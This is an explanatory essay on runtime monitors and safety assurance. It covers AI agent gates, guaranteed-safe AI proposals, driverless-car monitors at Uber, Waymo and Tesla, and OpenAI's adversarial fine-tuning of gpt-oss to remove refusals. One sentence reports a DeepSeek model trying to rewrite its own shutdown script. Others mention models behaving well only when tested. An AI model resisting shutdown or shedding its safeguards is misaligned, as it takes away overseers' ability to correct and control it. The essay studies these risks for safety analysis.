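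Some researchers want to use the same approach for vehicles and drones that contain language models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda in which such models help interpret the scene and suggest plans but never control the vehicle directly. A Simplex layer switches to a verified controller if the vehicle is about to do something unsafe. Shared sensors are a problem here because the models also help build the scene description that the rest of the system relies on. If a model mistakes a pedestrian for a statue, the monitor may do the same. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread this way and want each component to report "unknown" when it is unsure.

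For agents that act only through software, Ferrando builds on AgentSpec, an earlier system for enforcing rules on agents. Ferrando's tool, AgenticRV, connects existing monitors to common agent frameworks. In one example, an agent repairs computer systems after a failure. One monitor lets the agent begin a repair only if someone has approved it and the agent has recently saved a checkpoint. Another examines the content and destination of the report the agent sends. In a controlled experiment, Ferrando found that neither monitor could enforce both requirements alone.

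Timing is easier for software agents than for aircraft, because a gate can hold a repair command until the monitor has decided, but an aircraft can't be paused in flight. However, a single command from an agent can delete a whole database, whereas a car can travel only about 2 m between checks. The monitor has to recognise a dangerous command before it runs, because there is no safety margin in which to correct a mistake.

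A monitor's usual fallback is to block the agent's action. This is often safe, but if the monitor blocks a repair, the failure continues, and if it blocks the second half of a transfer between accounts, the money may end up in neither account. Ferrando's proof covers only gates that allow or block. If the monitor substitutes a different action, someone has to check that action separately. Agents therefore still lack a general equivalent of the F-16's escape manoeuvre, which engineers can verify once and the aircraft can use every time.

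Returning control is difficult if the monitor treats a past violation as permanent. A monitor that enforces "the agent never requests an unapproved repair" keeps reporting a violation after the first such request, even if it blocked the repair, so it may refuse every later request, including approved ones. Resetting the monitor after each refusal could erase the record that someone had withdrawn an approval. Ferrando recommends a gate that keeps the relevant history and checks only whether the current request is allowed.

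The shared-sensor problem also arises with agents. A language model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval, so the monitor needs a separate record. If that record omits which task each approval was for, the monitor cannot tell an approved repair from an unapproved one that looks the same. Ferrando proves that if a monitor receives the same information in two situations that require different answers, it cannot answer correctly in both. It can refuse both to be safe, but then it blocks some actions needlessly.

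The need for a measurable hazard restricts agents more than the other limits do. A daily cap on payments is measurable, much like a braking distance, but there is no such measure for misleading a customer or revealing a secret in different words. A developer can prove that a gate enforces the cap, but that proof doesn't justify removing the classifiers and human reviewers that look for the other harms.

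## Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety

Runtime assurance works for hazards that engineers can measure, which leaves out much of the harm an AI agent could do. Some researchers hope to go further and build AI whose effects on the world come with a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls such designs guaranteed safe AI.

Proponents of guaranteed safety argue that testing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof would cover every case that its assumptions allow, and a regulator could check it without trusting the company or the AI that wrote it. Proofs could also be cheaper in the long run, because developers have to repeat evaluations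 for each new model but could reuse specifications and methods of proof.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model or an upper limit on the probability of a violation within that model.

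To prove that the infusion pump described earlier limits the morphine as well as the volume, the manufacturer needs a world model, in this case a model of the bag's contents. Suppose the limit is 10 mg an hour and the model allows any concentration from 0.9 to 1.1 mg/mL. In the worst case, 10 mg of morphine takes up 10 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9.09 mL, so the software must release no more than 9.09 mL in an hour. The model does not have to predict the exact concentration, as long as its range includes the true value. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people similarly, by listing possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

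They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | Intermediate example | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | A specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
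| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: automated attacks on the system from outside | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level for one part cannot make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof based on a level 1 world model, which is a trained black-box simulator, would show only that the AI is safe in the simulator.

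### Proof-carrying AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the 2024 paper, had already made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code. Neural networks could discover useful methods but are too messy to verify, so other AI systems would rewrite those methods as ordinary programs with proofs. Computer chips would not run a program without a valid proof. DNA synthesisers and drones would have similar checks, so a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would have to get past several checks.

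Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the AI or its proof.

They also argue that proof is the only safe option. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument holds for a machine that matches its formal model exactly, but it overstates the danger because a possible violation can be extremely unlikely. For example, a lucky guess can open any digital lock, but the chance of guessing a random 128-bit key is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The argument also overlooks attacks such as Spectre, which exploit behaviour that the formal model leaves out.

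### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that powerful AI should always have one.

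That plan has changed because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis (Ammann, May 2026). ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for proof because it expected many of the abilities it needed to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025).

The programme now develops open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and cybersecurity is the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. These projects will test verified software much more than the idea of a general AI with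 guaranteed behaviour.

### Whether the proposals keep runtime monitors

None of the three proposals would remove runtime checks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and, if any appear, handing control to a trustworthy backup. They recommend this in general terms, but in their self-driving car example they say that the system should include such monitors. These are assumption monitors, and the backup works like the fallback in a Simplex design.

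Tegmark and Omohundro would have secure hardware check a proof before it allows an action. This check is itself a runtime monitor, because it blocks the action until the check is complete. They would skip it only for programs that an operating system has already checked, which it could keep a record of. Skipping the check is safe only while the program and the specification stay the same. They also want sensors that detect tampering with the hardware, and several sensors whose readings can be compared.

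Ammann keeps runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defence. For physical systems, the thesis describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together, so removing the monitor would invalidate the certificate. Ammann does hope that, with strong enough guarantees, AI could work without a human overseeing every step in areas that now require it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He was commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defence of the approach. An unconditional guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but these guarantees depend on a world model, and a proof cannot establish that the model still matches the world. The word "guaranteed" does make it easy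 to think they are unconditional.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world completely. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

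Ammann replies that an incomplete model can still be sound, like the range of concentrations for the pump. Omohundro adds, in the comments on Dickson's essay, that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever already exists. Both replies are convincing for machines but weaker where people are involved, because a range wide enough to include everything a person might do may rule out every useful action. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would construct such a range for human psychology.

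Dickson next objects that no usable specification of harm exists. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation is no easier to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context.

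Omohundro answers that a DNA synthesiser needs only a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board could draw up. The machine's designers would then have to prove only that it makes nothing else. This is much easier to prove, although the board still has to judge each sequence. The harder version that Dickson discusses was already in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers such verification far beyond current biology.

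Even a perfect model needs accurate starting data. Dickson points out that Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot provide this data, and propose estimating it from observations with cautious allowances for error. Dickson finds this inadequate because they mention it only in a footnote. For an engineered system, the answer is often to install more sensors, so Dickson's objection about starting data is also an argument for keeping monitors.

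Dickson also doubts that a user could tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they are using online. He expects such proofs would need continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper sensors partly address this problem, and Ammann lists it among those ARIA still has to solve.

Dickson writes that supporters of the approach mostly hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero, which is unfair to the 2024 paper. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm. The criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they want AI that provably never lies or escapes.

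### AI-written proofs and verified code

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. In 2023, the best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite was a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in an existing library, but they correctly expected rapid progress. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought that major help against serious threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. AI already provides that help against software faults.

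Verified systems such as seL4 and CompCert each took years of expert work. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a recent Anthropic project that produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, drawn from a Google programme that tests software with generated inputs. The proofs average nearly 1.5 million lines per library. They cover the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Anthropic reports that the work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years.

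Other results from 2026 point the same way:

- *WybeCoder* (2026) reports raising the score on Verina, a test of writing and verifying programs, from 15% to 55% with a small computing budget.
- *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that an ordinary coding agent, given a whole lemma to prove, did better than systems built specially for proof.
- In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), a verified interpreter passed all 265 tests of its 47 instructions, with no crashes or hangs. A language model wrote the tests, so they may share its misunderstandings.
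- Harmonic, an AI company, used its agent Aristotle to fix bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and prove a faster version equivalent, as Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*.

Success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to software verification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Lean has many benchmarks for mathematics but only a handful for verified code. There is also a theoretical limit. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that even simplified versions of the task of an AI verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Programs designed for verification may avoid the hardest cases.

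A more important difference is that mathematicians have usually studied the statement of a famous theorem for years, while the specification of a new program may be long, recent and barely reviewed. The theorem also does not depend on how a sensor or a customer behaves, as a program's specification can. Verified code does not by itself give Tegmark and Omohundro the verified AI they want, because someone would still have to turn what a neural network has learned into an ordinary program. Proofs about language models themselves still cover only narrow properties.

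### Choosing specifications and validating assumptions

Suppose a verified system costs £1 million, with £900,000 for the proof and £100,000 for writing the specification and validating the assumptions. If the proof becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to £109,000, and the specification and assumptions account for 92% of it. Ammann expects trust to shift similarly towards the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

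The Signal proof mentioned earlier, for example, has about 250 lines for every line of specification or processor rules that people must trust. A computer can check the proof, but a person would need 260 hours to read the 26,000 trusted lines once at 100 lines an hour.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions disagree. That would be useful, but the person choosing between the versions still has to know which behaviour is right. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process in which an AI agent writes both specifications and proofs. The process still includes testing and human review.

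Even if proofs become easy to produce, their assumptions will still need evidence from outside the proof. Some of the choices are political, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and who should lose power first. ARIA is funding research on how the people affected could make such decisions.

### A power grid and a general assistant

A power grid suits these proposals because engineers can measure its main hazards. Suppose the frequency must stay within 0.5 hertz of 50, and an AI controller acts once a second. Each action removes a fifth of any deviation, while changes in supply and demand add at most *w* hertz. If the deviation is within the limit now, then one second later it is at most

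0.8 × 0.5 + *w* = 0.4 + *w*

The frequency therefore stays within the limit as long as *w* is no more than 0.1. The proof covers every pattern of demand that meets this condition, including patterns nobody has seen before. But if a large power station fails and shifts the frequency by 0.3 hertz in a second, the deviation could reach 0.7 hertz.

A real grid is far more complicated, and Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof about a neural controller may not be feasible. The thesis suggests training another network to find a certificate, such as a function that behaves like stored energy and decreases as the grid settles. A small trusted program could check the certificate with much less computation than it takes to find one.

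Dalrymple and colleagues also show how the risk of an error in the world model grows over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proved property holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in a billion and one step per second, this lower bound is about 97% for a year and 99.99% for a day. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. Daily renewal would reduce the risk over a year only if engineers also used each day's measurements to correct the model.

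For this grid, a proof could justify removing a check that recalculates whether each command keeps the modelled frequency within its limit. It might also justify ending human approval of routine commands. The operator would still need sensors to measure *w*. It would also need a backup that could disconnect some customers, because switching off the controller would not make the grid safe.

A general assistant has no equivalent of the 0.5 hertz limit. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, but there is no agreed formal specification of harm and no reliable way to read what a model represents as true. A simpler substitute, such as a classifier score, may stop tracking harm once developers train the assistant to satisfy it.

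Developers can still prove limits on the software around the assistant, as with the cap on payments. For example, they could prove that it cannot send files outside the company. Such a proof could make a second check on that channel unnecessary, but it would not replace the classifier or reviewer that looks for dangerous medical advice in ordinary replies.

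## Removing the human safety monitor from driverless cars

Companies developing driverless cars usually put an employee behind the wheel as a runtime monitor, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Waymo and Tesla now carry passengers without one. Uber kept a monitor in its test cars but weakened the protections around that person, and in 2018 one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

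At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted to drive itself hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the fullest account.

The car left the factory with a Volvo system that warns of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving. The two companies said this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation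 assumed perfect sensors, but a standard XC90 also either missed a dummy or slowed down considerably when a British research centre repeated the crash on a test track.

Uber's software could also brake, but its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. So when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. If firm braking could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, although braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

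The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, waited a second and sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

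The operator was the only remaining safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person so that it could put more cars on the road. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for five of the last six seconds and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time.

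### Relying on a weak monitor

Uber had good reason to know that its operators were weak monitors. People are poor at watching automation that seldom fails, and they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had driven it 73 times in automated mode. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, but they had still caught 18 people breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

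A weak monitor can leave a system less safe than no monitor if engineers give up stronger protections because of it. Uber, for example, had suppressed its software's braking partly because an operator was there to step in. The removal rule from the discussion of Sizewell B doesn't account for this effect. It implies that a monitor that misses most failures is worth little, so removing it should do little harm.

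Uber added independent protections after a fatal crash, as AECL had added interlocks to the Therac-25 after patients died. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's system on during automated driving. It had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority. These changes resolved, in at most nine months, the conflict that had justified switching Volvo's system off. Uber's software no longer delayed braking by one second. Each car again carried two people, and a camera alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

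### How Waymo took the driver out

In an early application to run driverless cars in California, Waymo cited 5 million miles on public roads, more than a billion simulated miles a year and thousands of other tests. It had already introduced cars without a test driver around Phoenix. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so 5 million miles were too few to show whether Waymo's cars were less deadly, and the decision had to rest mainly on other evidence.

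Waymo organises that evidence into a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the case must show an absence of unreasonable risk and covers the whole ride-hailing service, including the staff who support the cars. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new release. For one, engineers test how the software handles conflicts that other road users start, and compare its performance with a reference such as a model of an unimpaired driver watching the hazard. For another, they combine real and simulated collisions to predict a crash rate per million miles. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic laws, cars that stop in bad places, and scenarios that could cause severe injuries.

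The 2025 paper does not state the thresholds for passing, although it cites other publications on how Waymo sets some of its targets. It also says that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one figure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo checks but know much less about how strict those checks are.

Each approval applies to one combination of software, vehicle and operating area. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats the analysis before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. It also removes the driver in stages. In July 2026 Waymo announced that its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would soon drive with nobody behind the wheel, at first only for employees. At the same time it began testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. In Dallas, where anyone could already hail a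 driverless car, it planned driverless tests on freeways before carrying the public on them. California also requires stages, and a Waymo filing lists separate programmes there for pilots and full deployment, with and without a driver.

Some monitors remained. A car in an unusual situation can send a remote employee a request for information or advice, but these employees never steer or brake. Waymo also has an assumption monitor for the fleet. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking whether the cars' performance meets the metrics on which their approval was based. Neither monitor can stop a car that is one second away from hitting a pedestrian. Waymo removed its monitor for fast hazards and kept those for slow problems, such as a blocked road or a gradual rise in minor crashes.

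### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges account for random variation in Waymo's counts, but not for errors in the human baseline.

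| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The baseline comes from police-reported crashes in the same counties and on similar streets, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. For the injury figure, Waymo also adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The comparison leaves out freeways, does not adjust for time of day and covers cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car could be safer than that average and still be less safe than a careful driver.

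Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report. With only three confirmed serious-injury crashes, three uncounted ones would double the rate, but it would take dozens to bring the rate close to that of human drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews several such studies, including an earlier Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. The estimate has barely changed since then, although the distance has grown 38-fold. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises research on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found that bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those of human drivers and 90% lower than those of people driving the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on this research with Waymo, so it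 is not fully independent.

None of these studies compares driverless Waymo cars with Waymo cars that still have a safety driver, so they do not show how many crashes a safety driver would have prevented. They do set an upper limit, because even a perfect monitor could have prevented only three serious crashes, or one every 90 million miles. If the cars average 15 mph, preventing one would take 6 million hours of monitoring. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, that would cost $150 million for each serious crash prevented, though the same monitoring could also prevent up to 60 less serious injury crashes. If bad luck had tripled the number of serious crashes, the cost would still be about $50 million each. The removal looks justified on these figures, but Waymo could not have known them when it first took the driver out.

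### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic*, 2025). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, presented the observers as an extra precaution for the first months. In January 2026 he announced the first rides without an observer in the car.

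On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). Uber could restore its second operator within months because its cars still had seats and controls for people, but Tesla would have to use a different vehicle to do the same. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was in contact with the company. *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination* (Gastelu, 2026) adds that the agency is examining how Tesla self-certified the vehicle.

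Tesla's main public argument is that its Full Self-Driving software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. But in privately owned cars, a driver has to supervise the software, so the figure describes the software and its monitor together, much like the Therac-20's injury-free record with its interlocks in place. It does not show how often the software would crash without supervision.

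The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, also disputes the figure, arguing that Tesla's methods understate crashes and that both its supervised cars and its robotaxis have recently been crashing more per mile. Motorhead also counts five interventions by remote operators and questions whether the cars really drive themselves. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla classified one crash as a remote operator collision. If Tesla's remote staff can drive the cars, the company has moved part of the monitor's job to people outside the car, who depend on cameras and a network connection.

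Other incidents are harder to interpret. TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms* describes one before the Cybercab's launch. The Cybercab then had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Eight could be many or few, depending on how far the cars had driven and how severe the crashes were. Companies must report even minor contact that causes damage. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing, as Waymo does, its driverless mileage, its crashes by severity, and the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas.

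### How many miles are enough

The earlier rule for failure-free trials also applies to miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that its rate of deaths per mile is below 3/*n*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

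*n* = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

One death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Uber's 50,000 trips around an 11.2-mile loop total about 560,000 miles. Even with no deaths before the crash, that distance could show only that the fatality rate was below about 490 times human drivers' rate.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet must be about 13 times safer than human drivers to have an 80% chance. Waiting for such proof also has a downside, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument works only if the cars are in fact safer, which the mileage test is supposed to show.

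Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the company says that is still too few to report deaths separately, and its three serious crashes may include fatal ones. The national death rate, the baseline for comparison, also counts deaths differently. If two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, that death is counted against the mileage of both cars, but if one of the cars is a robotaxi, the company counts the whole death against its own fleet's mileage. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so ignoring this difference can make a robotaxi fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

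Developers can learn sooner from events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries and airbag deployments, provided these rise and fall with deaths. They can also use simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation predicts what people and cars would do.

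### New cities and new software

The 3/*n* rule assumes the same rate applies to every mile. A new city may have a different rate, so miles driven elsewhere may be weaker evidence of safety there. Waymo has had no confirmed serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and its website shows a 100% reduction for all three. The table applies the rule to each city separately.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
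|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence by itself. Atlanta's does not rule out that the cars are worse than human drivers, so confidence there has to come from other cities' records. Relying on those records is reasonable if the streets and drivers are similar, but less so for a city with heavy snow. Insurers have the same problem when they price a new area, and actuaries often solve it by starting from experience elsewhere and giving local results more weight as they accumulate.

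A software update changes the car. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a major update every six weeks. Each version covers 24 million miles, and even with no deaths, those miles can show only that its fatality rate is less than about 11 times the human rate. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too little data. The combined figure describes the current version only if updates do not make the cars less safe, and Waymo checks this before each release by comparing the new version's predicted collisions with those of earlier versions. The evidence for a new version therefore depends heavily on static assurance, even when the fleet has a long record.

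Staged removal limits the harm if that assurance is wrong. At the average human rate in Waymo's cities, a new driverless fleet covering 100,000 miles a week would have a serious crash about once every 48 weeks. If the fleet were ten times worse, it would have one about every five weeks, and less serious crashes would probably reveal the problem sooner. Starting with employees as passengers does not protect pedestrians, so the size of the fleet matters more for them.

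## Releasing gpt-oss without developer monitoring

Uber put a second person back in its test cars after the crash in Tempe. A company that publishes a language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, cannot restore monitoring in the same way, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers indefinitely.

When people use a model through its developer's website, the developer can screen their requests, close accounts and add new checks if the model proves more dangerous than expected. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that downloaded models have no such filters and that nobody can revoke access to them. A provider's guardrails can make a large difference. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without them and 12% of the time with them, according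 to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

A hospital or bank that runs a downloaded model can add its own filters, logs and reviewers. These help against the model's mistakes and customers' misuse, but someone who downloads a model to cause harm will not install them. For deliberate misuse, the decision to publish therefore rests almost entirely on static assurance.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b without developer monitoring on 5 August 2025. It tested the larger model for dangerous capabilities and explained its decision in unusual detail.

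### An argument that does not rely on refusals

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. But in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it acknowledges that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. OpenAI therefore took the role of an attacker before the release, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

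OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss until it almost never refused unsafe requests, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

OpenAI mainly asked whether these versions reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but OpenAI tested only the ordinary model for this, because it thought a little more training was unlikely to make much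 difference.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. This is an inability argument, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. OpenAI also claimed that the retrained model, which no longer refuses harmful requests, adds little risk because attackers could already get nearly as much help from other open models.

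One test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version scored higher than the experts. A safety argument based on refusals would have failed against anyone able to retrain the model.

### Results in biology and hacking

The table compares the version trained for biology with human experts.

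| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% on average | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% on a stricter measure | Below both |
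| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

The inability argument in biology thus depended heavily on the model's weakness at correcting laboratory procedures. A novice who cannot work out why an experiment failed could plausibly get stuck, even if the model answers other questions well. But these are written tests, mostly on harmless material, and none of them directly measures how much a novice could achieve with the model's help.

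OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model that it had rated below High. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on everything else. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained gpt-oss was not clearly far below the High threshold, since OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

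The evidence on hacking was stronger. OpenAI found that the version trained for hacking scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level competition puzzles. It also tested models in five simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack, and none succeeded without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not reveal hidden ability.

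Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that many would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

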